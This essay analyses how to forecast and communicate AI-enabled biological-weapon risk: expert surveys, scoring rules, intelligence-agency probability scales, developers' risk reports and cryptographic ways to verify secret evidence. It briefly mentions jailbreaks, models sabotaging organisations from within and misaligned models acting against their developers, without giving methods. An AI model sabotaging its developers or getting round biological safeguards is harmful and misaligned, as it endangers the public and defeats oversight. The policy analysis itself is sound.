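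The estimates in the second and third rows are surprising. An AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus would be far more alarming than one that did well on a troubleshooting test, yet the median expert gave it a slightly lower risk (1.25% versus 1.5%). With only 46 experts, the gap may be noise. Participants may also have read the test result as a sign of wider abilities, such as help for experts. A conditional estimate shows how high people would put the risk if they learned that the condition had come true, which may differ from how much the ability itself adds to the risk.

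Safeguards lower the estimate to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. They included protection against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep leading models' weights private. Developers still publish the weights of capable models, so the 0.4% estimate assumes conditions that do not hold in 2026.

The panel was badly wrong about timing. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought that no LLM would match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how groups of virologists did on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top group by April 2025. A second ability, giving strong answers to long written questions about making biological threats, had probably also arrived earlier than the panel expected.

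This mistake does not show whether 0.3% was too low. The danger may be coming sooner than the panel thought, or the test may have been easier for an LLM than the panel expected, which would make passing it a weaker sign of danger.

### After the condition came true

The survey's conditional estimate assumed that an LLM would reach the virologists' level by early 2026. That has happened, so anyone who still agrees with the median expert would now put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%.

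A later panel did not, even though o3 had by then matched the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial, which the institute first heard about in August 2025. It asked about almost the same event in the same year, but also counted epidemics that do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

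The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Some members of the second panel may not have known about the test result. Others may have stopped taking the result seriously once a chatbot had achieved it. Either way, the 1.5% is a poor guide to what forecasters believe now, and anyone who cites it as the current expert estimate should mention the later figure.

The two surveys agree much more closely about laboratory work. The first panel's median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and the second panel's was 1.3% if half the participants in a repeat of the trial completed its core tasks. Conditional questions may therefore produce more consistent forecasts when the condition is a measure of what people can do with AI than when it is a score on a written test.

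A forecaster's conditional answers must also be consistent with their unconditional one. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a condition is met cannot think the condition more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This rule applies to each person's answers but not necessarily to group medians. An organiser can therefore catch some inconsistent forecasts without waiting for 2028.

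### Scores that barely differ

The outcome will be of little use for scoring these forecasts. If 2028 passes without a large epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% gets 0.000225. Someone who believes 1.5% but states 0.3% worsens their expected score by 0.000144. Stating 60% while believing 50% worsens it by 0.01, about 70 times as much. A forecaster who wants a good average score therefore has almost no reason to think hard about the rare event.

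The logarithmic score, another standard measure, penalises overconfidence more heavily. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The 0.3% forecaster does better by 0.012 in each quiet year and worse by 1.6 in a year with an epidemic, so one epidemic would cancel out the gains from 133 quiet years. This gives forecasters more reason to be careful, but a single event would determine which of them scored better overall.

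Bundling rare events into one forecast makes it easier to get a meaningful score quickly. GovAI cites a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. But a single chemical attack would have counted, and it would have provided no evidence about the risk of a biological one.

Some questions would also be hazardous to publish. If experts estimate how much each of thirteen abilities would raise the risk, ranking their answers roughly ranks the obstacles that attackers face. The institute's published examples are broad enough to reveal little. Organisers can keep the abilities general, ask for numbers without written reasons, and publish only the pooled result.

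### Indicators that arrive sooner

A near-term indicator is an event, observable within a year or two, that should be more likely if the large claim is true. Active Site's trial is an example. Before its results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions of how many novices would finish the three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
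| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists predicted least accurately even though they knew the work best, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. These predictions could prove badly wrong within months, unlike a forecast of an epidemic.

The result changed opinion about the large risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of an epidemic in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Accuracy in forecasting the trial was not closely related to views on the risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters started at 0.18%, not far below everyone else, and ended at 0.10%.

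Correctly predicting the trial's result is good evidence that a forecaster understands how novices use LLMs in a laboratory, but weak evidence that the forecaster is right about the risk of an epidemic, because that risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they would be caught and whether the agent would spread. Ho and Berg add that a laboratory trial can overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and can understate it by ending too soon or by recruiting people less motivated than a real attacker.

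The median forecaster expects 7% of the LLM group to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lie between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within that range. The range shows how closely the forecasters agree, and chance alone could easily produce a result outside it. A resolvable version of the question should state how large a miss would count against the forecasts.

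Quiz scores are available even sooner, but they need to come from a tester with no stake in the result. Ho and Berg note that AI companies may have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities or test for them too little, because a bad result creates extra work before a launch. They suggest that tests by outsiders, such as government institutes, SecureBio or RAND, might be more trustworthy.

### Questions built around a disagreement

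Indicators are useful in a dispute when the two sides give different probabilities for the result, but for most indicators both sides expect the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a study, as one of the methods the institute has developed for improving forecasts.

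Suppose someone who warns about AI and a sceptic agree to ask whether at least 20% of novices with an LLM will finish the core tasks in a trial that reports by the end of 2028. Each also states in advance how the answer would affect their estimate of the yearly risk of a large attack. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
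| Person who warns | 60% | 2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For the person who warns, it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% = 1.6%. The two estimates now differ by a factor of about 13. They would differ by a factor of about seven after a "yes" and by a factor of ten after a "no".

On the trial question, a "yes" would clearly favour the person who warns, who thought it six times as likely as the other person did. But most of their disagreement about attacks would remain, so its main source must be something the trial does not measure, perhaps the number of people who would try. They therefore need a second question about attempts, such as how many people courts in a given list of countries will convict of preparing a biological attack between 2027 and 2029. Answers to both questions would narrow the dispute more than either alone,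 though the number of convictions also depends on police work.

A pair like this works only if both sides commit to the whole row. If a sceptic gives "yes" a 10% chance but won't say how a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk, the answer can turn out to be "yes" without them having to revise their conclusion.

### Asking what experts will conclude

If no event is likely to settle a claim in time, forecasters can predict what qualified people will conclude after reviewing the evidence. The Manifold question about uplift by 2030 works this way. It can resolve "yes" if, for example, any of four bodies explicitly states that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Six traders had put the probability of "yes" at 70%.

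That design makes a "yes" resolution too easy. If each of the four organizations had an independent 10% chance of overstating the case, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies. Two others, the British and American AI safety institutes, have changed their names, so the question needs a rule about successors. The question's title refers to people with a high-school education, but the resolution rule uses only the term "non-expert".

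Manifold's question *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* left unclear whether help for experts counted. A commenter quoted OpenAI's finding that its o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, and suggested that the help for experts might already be enough for a "yes".

A panel with a fixed question would avoid most of this. Each side could name three members, and the two sides could agree on three more. The panel would spend six months reviewing the evidence, then vote on whether the LLMs of 2029 at least double a science graduate's chance of completing a stated series of laboratory tasks.

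The panel's verdict would still be an opinion. Suppose the panel votes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance should then give a "yes" vote a 26% chance, because most "yes" votes would be mistakes. A "yes" should raise their confidence in the claim to about 31%. A report that quoted the 26% as the chance that the claim is true would more than double the apparent risk.

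Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, the question closest to the public debate, is due to resolve at the end of 2026. It is based on Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and covers both private and public models. A high-level plan without the important details would not be enough for the question to resolve "yes". One trader pointed out that a company would probably announce such an ability only in vague terms, if at all. The question's creator replied that vague wording would not count but that rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge probably would, and thought this was roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's High.

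Both companies have since applied those labels as a precaution. If a label is enough to resolve the question, the answer became "yes" in May 2025, but the label is irrelevant if the answer depends on the experiments. The question was still open in October 2025, at 64%, and that figure reflects both the traders' views of the models and their guesses about how the author would decide.

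## What intelligence agencies' rules on wording offer

Intelligence agencies regularly tell governments, and sometimes the public, how likely a threat is without revealing how they know. In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

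No attack came, so on the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04 and one of 80% would have scored 0.64. The board published a phrase instead of a probability, so nobody could score its members' forecasts.

### Kent's odds table

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that assigned probabilities to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant a 93% chance, give or take about six points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about five.

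The table leaves out "possible". Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". He treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for "possible". Under this rule, Nabi would be admitting that the odds are unknown when warning that the next biological threat "may" begin on a laptop. It is legitimate to tell this to a government that has to plan for contingencies, but Kent cautioned that readers stop noticing "possibles" if they get too many of them.

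Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought his numbers gave language a "bogus precision". They liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without committing the writer to any. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully a writer chooses the words.

### The American and British scales

American analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

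| American term | Band | British term | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
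| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The same word can cover different odds in the United States and Britain. An American analyst can call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". Outside government, someone who calls an AI-enabled attack a "realistic possibility" may mean only that it could happen.

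British and American intelligence agencies both separate likelihood from confidence, which is a judgment of how good the basis for an estimate is. Suppose two analysts each put the yearly chance of an attack at 1%, one after studying a long record of similar attacks and the other after a morning's reading. They agree on the likelihood, but a single new study should change the second analyst's estimate much more. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

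Likelihood and confidence are not always independent, since weak evidence should also affect the likelihood. "Almost certain, with low confidence" makes little sense, because an analyst with poor evidence has no grounds for near-certainty. "Very unlikely, with low confidence" is easier to defend when the event is rare, since rarity alone can justify a low starting estimate.

ODNI also requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change the judgement. They must say how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) comes close to Popper's requirement by saying that judgements should be "falsifiable" and should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Amodei's "sooner or later" would not meet this standard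 because it gives no timeframe.

### Whether readers understand the terms

A fixed vocabulary helps only if readers know what it means. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early survey of intelligence professionals, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. Dhami (2018) warns that misreadings can compound when one agency builds on another's reports.

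*Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American terms on 924 people online. Participants read statements containing the terms and gave the probabilities they thought the writer meant. With the words alone, their answers matched the official bands 32% of the time on average. When the band appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", this rose to 66%. Giving people a link to the full table, or a box that appeared when they pointed at the term, made little difference.

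The result supports the poets' point about readers, but it also suggests that printing the numbers in the sentence is an easy way to reduce misreading. Even with the numbers printed, a third of answers fell outside the band. British analysts prefer words because numbers can make a judgement look more exact than the evidence allows. Printing a range beside the word avoids most of that problem.

### One source in Germany

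The standard example of confident wording on weak evidence also concerns biological weapons. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. It expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and in some areas expanding them, but did not explain what its confidence levels meant. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no such mobile facilities.

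A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that nearly all the information about the mobile facilities had come from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. He had invented it. German intelligence controlled access to him, so American analysts relied on reports of what he had told his handlers. The commission also found that intelligence leaders had failed to pass serious doubts about him on to policymakers.

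Separating likelihood from confidence would not have been enough to prevent this, because the analysts believed the story and could have written "high confidence" in a separate sentence. The rule on sources is more useful. ODNI now asks analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including their access, motives and possible bias, and strongly encourages a summary of which ones matter most. The estimate could have included the sentence "This judgement rests almost entirely on one defector, whom our officers have not been able to question." That would have prompted any careful reader to ask for more, without revealing the defector's name or location.

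Readers of the public version had even less information. A Senate inquiry found in 2004 that the agencies had removed caveats that appeared in the classified estimate. Protecting a source can be a good reason to leave out a name, but not to make a judgement sound firmer than it is.

Agencies can also earn trust by publishing judgements that readers can soon check against events. Britain's Defence Intelligence posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine in 2022, and later published regular assessments using the yardstick's terms. Davies, who studies intelligence at Brunel University, says reactions ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal of the updates as an influence operation. Sceptical readers could at least compare the updates with what happened later in the war. Biological attacks are rare, so readers have few chances to check forecasts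 of them in this way, and the description of the evidence matters more.

### Rewriting "very low but not negligible"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rates its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It gives the same rating to the risk that a model sabotages an organisation from within. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The ratings imply a rough order, but Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to them.

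Anthropic also applies the phrase to two different quantities: the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems, and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. These could be far apart, so each needs its own number. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models that together raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. Each company adds almost nothing to the risk from the others, because an attacker without access to one model could use another, but the industry as a whole adds 0.1 points.

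The table rewrites the rating for the risk that Anthropic adds to other developers' systems, following the agencies' rules. The probabilities and cutoffs are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | From March 2026 to February 2027, our models add between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the probability that a small group with limited resources kills at least 10,000 people with a known biological weapon |
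| Confidence | Low. We rely on written tests and a short planning trial, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge |
| Assumptions | Our filters check every conversation except those of vetted users. A non-expert would need weeks of guidance |
| Would raise the estimate | A jailbreak that works on a wide range of biological questions circulates publicly for more than a month |
| Would lower the estimate | In a laboratory trial with at least 500 novices in each group, the unprotected model raises completion by less than a quarter |

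None of this would help an attacker. Readers would know how large a risk Anthropic has in mind and what would change its view, though the claim would still lack some details needed for a full specification, such as the attackers' training and budget.

An indicator is useful only if someone is watching for it. Anthropic pays contractors to search for jailbreaks being sold or shared online. In 2025 it also described reviewing past conversations as a possible way to identify jailbreaks in use, but it has since given this less priority because it did not find the results useful enough to act on.

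The line for assumptions would have been useful within months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a gap in the filtering of contractor chats that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The February rating falls within that period. The gap may have added little danger if the contractors were doing ordinary work. But if Anthropic had listed complete filter coverage as an assumption in February, readers would have known in August which part of the argument had failed.

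The August report also shows why likelihood and confidence need separate ratings. Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. Someone who saw only the two ratings would conclude that the danger had grown. An analyst following Directive 203 could have kept the likelihood the same and lowered the confidence.

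A rating can also stay the same when the evidence changes. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, says Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, but still called the risk "very low but not negligible". Better safeguards might have offset the model's greater capability, or the risk might have grown tenfold and still fit the phrase. The American rule on explaining changes would require Anthropic to say which of these happened.

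Outside reviews suggest that some of Anthropic's confidence levels should be modest. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, which is not specific to biology, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the company's later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. That finding depends heavily on human assessments that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic could be right on both points, but an analyst would have to disclose how limited that evidence is.

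### Risks below 1%

Developers can't adopt the agencies' vocabulary unchanged, because its lowest bands are too coarse for this dispute. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.3%, the median expert's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. On the British scale, both that figure and the survey's 1.5% for more capable AI are a "remote chance". So are yearly risks of one in 50 and one in 50,000, the points at which the invented law and filter became worthwhile.

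Applying an agency's scale to a phrase from another source can make a small risk sound large. A heading in Anthropic's August report calls one form of severe misalignment "very unlikely", which would mean a 5 to 20% chance on the US intelligence scale. Anyone who quotes such a phrase needs to check which scale, if any, the writer was using.

Choosing a longer period partly solves this problem. Over ten years, a constant yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%, which fall into different American bands, "almost no chance" and "very unlikely". But AI models change so fast that few people would expect the yearly risk to stay constant for a decade. Very small risks also remain very small, since one in 50,000 a year adds up to only 0.02% over ten years.

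Governments already use finer scales elsewhere. Britain generally considers a risk in its National Security Risk Assessment if it has at least a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A possible attack can also qualify without a probability if there is credible evidence that someone intends and is able to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

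Developers could divide the range below 1% into bands that each span a factor of ten, such as one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Kent dropped his first table, which had 11 grades, because the distinctions were too sharp for the evidence. That objection applies less to tenfold bands, which claim less precision than the term "very unlikely" does. The upper limit of "very unlikely" is only four times its lower limit.

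## Checking hazardous evidence without publishing it

Careful wording tells readers how likely a speaker thinks an attack is and how good the evidence is. But if the evidence is too dangerous to release, readers have to trust the speaker's account of it. Several methods let other people check part of the speaker's case, though each requires readers to trust something different.

### Showing the evidence to a few outsiders

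The simplest method is to let a few outsiders read the material and say publicly what they think. Anthropic did something like this before it published its five cases of suspected biological misuse in September 2026. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez read the report in advance. Weber oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. Monarez, a microbiologist, briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

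Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Monarez thought they supported the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that it did not know whether the research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised".

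Two experienced people read the report in advance and found its account alarming, but Volz says only that they reviewed the report, which doesn't establish that anyone checked the account against the chat records. The report's biology chapter names no outside reviewer, so readers can't tell what the two asked or whether Anthropic changed anything in response. Weber also wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. He may be right, but an endorsement from someone who doubted that policy would be more convincing.

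A sceptical reviewer's endorsement of secret evidence should raise a reader's confidence more than a friendly reviewer's. As a rough example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence is good. A friendly reviewer would endorse 95% of good cases and 70% of weak ones, so their endorsement raises the reader's estimate only to about 25%. A sceptic who would endorse 80% of good cases and 10% of weak ones raises it to about 67%.

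Companies also hire outsiders. *SecureBio*, a third-party summary, names SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science as developers of biology tests for Anthropic. Contractors like these can see hazardous questions and have the expertise to mark the answers. But the AI company pays them, and people who built a test are badly placed to judge whether it measures the right thing.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as their skill. If 20 qualified experts are evenly split on a question, three picked at random will all take the claimant's side about 11% of the time. A claimant who knows their views can pick a unanimous panel every time. Anthropic's current policy has rules on selecting outside reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the selection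 since April 2026. This gives some protection, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. Anthropic also decides whether a report is "significantly redacted", one of the two conditions GovAI gives for a compulsory outside review.

A larger panel can be riskier because more people could leak the material. If each reader has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five readers and 64% with 50. But the members of a small panel drawn from a small field may all miss the same errors. Three independent reviewers who each miss an error 30% of the time will all miss it in about 3% of cases. If they learned the subject from the same people, the figure could be close to 30%.

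### What governments and developers can't see

Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have an advantage over most private reviewers. They can employ people with security clearance, who can compare what a model does with classified information about who is trying to build weapons. Developers lack much of that information, as Anthropic has admitted, but the company also points out that they see real-world misuse that governments can't. A developer may therefore see a suspicious question without knowing that the user works for a laboratory known to an intelligence agency, and the agency may not know about the question. Cleared staff with access to the developer's records could connect the question to the laboratory.

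Such reviews largely depend on the developer's consent. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as warning that no US policy requires leading models to be assessed for biological risks that threaten national security. No law required Anthropic to publish its five cases either.

Government review can also be slow and closed. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, the RAND proposal, reports that the US government's own advisory board found that earlier rules on hazardous laboratory research had caught only a small fraction of the relevant work and offered limited transparency. According to researchers cited in the proposal, the government has rarely consulted the board on difficult experiments, although that was part of the board's original purpose. Giving an institute clearance therefore solves the problem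 of access, but the public still needs to know what the institute examined and concluded.

### Publishing everything except the content

A developer can also publish a test's design, sample and statistics while withholding the questions and answers. Suppose 25 people with a model average 60% on a secret test and 25 people without it average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. Anyone can calculate a gain of 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31. Outsiders can also judge whether the comparison group had a fair baseline and whether the developer kept to its original plan.

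Readers still have to trust that the questions concern dangerous work and that the graders marked the answers correctly. A test of harmless textbook knowledge could produce the same numbers.

Software companies face a similar problem, but usually for a shorter time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the details of over 99% of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, because nobody had fixed them yet. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) accepts that limiting the model to roughly 50 organisations was in many respects responsible, but contrasts this with what the public was given. The published figures included 181 usable attacks that the model made from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for its predecessor. A company can publish the details of a flaw once it has a patch and let anyone check them, but evidence about biological weaknesses may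 have to stay secret indefinitely.

A good redaction removes only what is hazardous and lists what is missing. Anthropic's September report falls short on both. It describes about 35 research efforts as mostly civilian science but, as Gounder notes, does not say how many had notable potential for misuse. That number would have helped readers without helping an attacker. The company also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, yet it named the virus in the first case, so it is unclear what it left out. It withheld the scientists' names for a different reason, because identifying them could expose them to harm. A list of omissions with the reason for each would let readers challenge weak reasons.

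### Harmless tasks that need similar skills

Researchers can avoid much of the secrecy by testing people on a harmless task that calls for the same skills as a dangerous one. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small laboratory trial at Los Alamos, list five requirements for such a task, in order of importance:

1. It is safe, even if participants make any of the likely mistakes.
2. It separates the groups, because few or no people can finish it without AI.
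3. It represents work that the attacker in question would have to do, with equipment that such an attacker could get.
4. It has independent parts, so that someone who fails one part can still try the next.
5. Its results depend on measurements rather than an observer's opinion.

Their own task was safe, but it was so easy that it didn't separate the groups well. Its stages also depended on one another, and only four of the ten participants reached the third day on their first attempt, so that attempt provided little evidence about the final stage.

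Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task that is both representative and hard enough would take an immense investment. They recommend starting with a representative task and adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples. The obstacles make a difference between the groups easier to detect, but each one that a real attacker would not face makes the task less realistic.

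Researchers can publish everything about a stand-in task, and a sceptic with a laboratory can repeat it. The result is evidence about performance on that task, but readers have to trust the claim that the dangerous work is similar, and explaining the similarity may itself be hazardous.

### Fixing a secret claim in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later that they made a particular claim on a particular date, without revealing the claim at the time. It has five steps:

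1. The author writes the claim in full, with its deadline and the result that would count against it.
2. The author adds a long random number to the text.
3. A computer runs the text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. With the common function SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one.
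4. The author publishes the string, called a hash, somewhere that independently records the date.
5. At an agreed time, the author gives the text and the random number to named reviewers. They run the same function and check that the result matches.

There are 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, so nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. The random number protects against guessing. If the secret part of a claim were one of 50 names, an outsider who knew the rest of the wording could hash all 50 versions and see which one matched. With a long random number in the text, the outsider would also have to guess the number.

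A cryptographic commitment could have settled part of the argument over the "missing pieces" of biological knowledge in Amodei's 2023 testimony. If he had published the hash of a list of those pieces in July 2023, reviewers could have checked the list against the hash in July 2026 and tested current models on each item. They could then have reported how many pieces the models supplied, say nine of twelve, without naming any.

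The hash would have proved what Amodei claimed and when, but not that the list was right. An author can also cheat by committing to ten different forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, the author has to number the commitments publicly and agree to reveal all of them. An author who refuses to reveal one should get no credit for it.

### Comparing secrets without revealing them

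Cryptographers have also found ways to check a secret without showing it to the checker. Companies that make synthetic DNA need to screen orders for hazardous sequences. A public list of those sequences would be an information hazard, and customers want to keep their orders private.

The SecureDNA system deals with both problems. The DNA company disguises an order with a random value that only it knows and sends the disguised version to several independent servers. Each server applies its share of a secret key, and the company then removes its disguise. This leaves a coded form of the order, which the system can compare with a list of hazards coded with the same key. The company can therefore screen an order without revealing it to the servers or seeing the list. *Analysis of the Security Design* (2025), an outside study of SecureDNA, explains that dividing the key among the servers avoids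 a single point of failure. It also notes that a malicious buyer can go to a supplier that does not screen.

A match shows only that a DNA order resembles something on the list. Customers and DNA companies have to trust the people who compiled the list, because they can't check it for omissions or mistakes.

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them learn the design. Earlier proposals called for measuring the warhead and passing the data through a device that removed the sensitive parts. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that an inspector could use such a device to steal data, or an owner could use it to make a fake look real.

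Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposed a method that never records the sensitive data. In a marble game that illustrates the principle, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him that the number is 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. If one cup held only 20, Alice could put 80 marbles in one bucket to hide the difference, but Bob would have a 50% chance of pairing that bucket with the wrong cup.

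In the warhead version, the owner secretly loads detectors with the "negative" of an image of a reference warhead, and the inspector chooses which detector goes with which object. Neutrons passing through a matching object fill in the negative and leave a uniform result that contains no information about the design. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five (the exact figure for five is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%). Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later showed that they could compare objects this way. The method proves only that two objects match, so someone still has to establish that the reference object is a real warhead.

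Neither technique can check a whole warning about AI, because the claim that a model would help novices kill thousands of people has no reference object to match. They could check smaller parts of the evidence. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) define a zero-knowledge proof as one that shares nothing beyond the validity of a claim. A developer could in principle use one to show that a published average follows from a secret set of marks, but the proof would not show that the marks were deserved.

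The warhead method also suggests a reason to prefer harmless stand-in tasks to redacted reports. Such tasks produce much less sensitive data, while a redacted report, like the filtering device, hides sensitive data that somebody has already collected.

### Opponents who agree on the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. Neither side can then dismiss the test because of its outcome. In 2023, 1a3orn similarly proposed that organisations with secret evidence should pay trusted opponents to examine it.

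Nobody appears to have published a full adversarial collaboration on AI and biological weapons, but the closest examples have some of its features. Forecasters with very different views predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, but they did not design the trial together. Reviewers checked Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk and gave their own figures, but only after seeing his.

When the evidence is secret, the sceptics also have to inspect the hidden tasks and accept them as fair before anyone knows the results.

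The public then has to trust the sceptics who took part. If one of them becomes alarmed, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was strong or the company was persuasive, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the sceptic from explaining. Participants could reduce this problem by each recording a probability before reading the evidence and another after reading it, before any discussion. If several sceptics changed their probabilities in the same direction, the shift would be harder to attribute to group pressure.

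### A combination with little to hide

Together, a stand-in trial, a commitment and a small mixed panel would meet most of the critics' demand. The table shows how they would apply to the claim that an LLM at least doubles a science graduate's chance of completing the laboratory work needed for a known contagious weapon.

| Part of the case | What the public sees | What only the panel sees |
|---|---|---|
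| Claim | Full wording, probability, deadline and the result that would lower the estimate | Nothing |
| Trial | Design, sample, harmless tasks and all results | Nothing |
| Link to a weapon | The hash of a document explaining what each task stands for | The document, before the trial starts |
| Verdict | Members' names, who chose them, and each vote | Any reasons that would be hazardous to publish |

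The panel could have two members chosen by the developer, two chosen by its critics, and a security-cleared member from a government institute. Before the trial, they would vote on whether the tasks are a fair substitute for the dangerous work. The hash would stop the developer from rewriting the explanation afterwards. If both of the critics' nominees voted against the tasks, readers would know which step of the argument was weak, though they could not know why.

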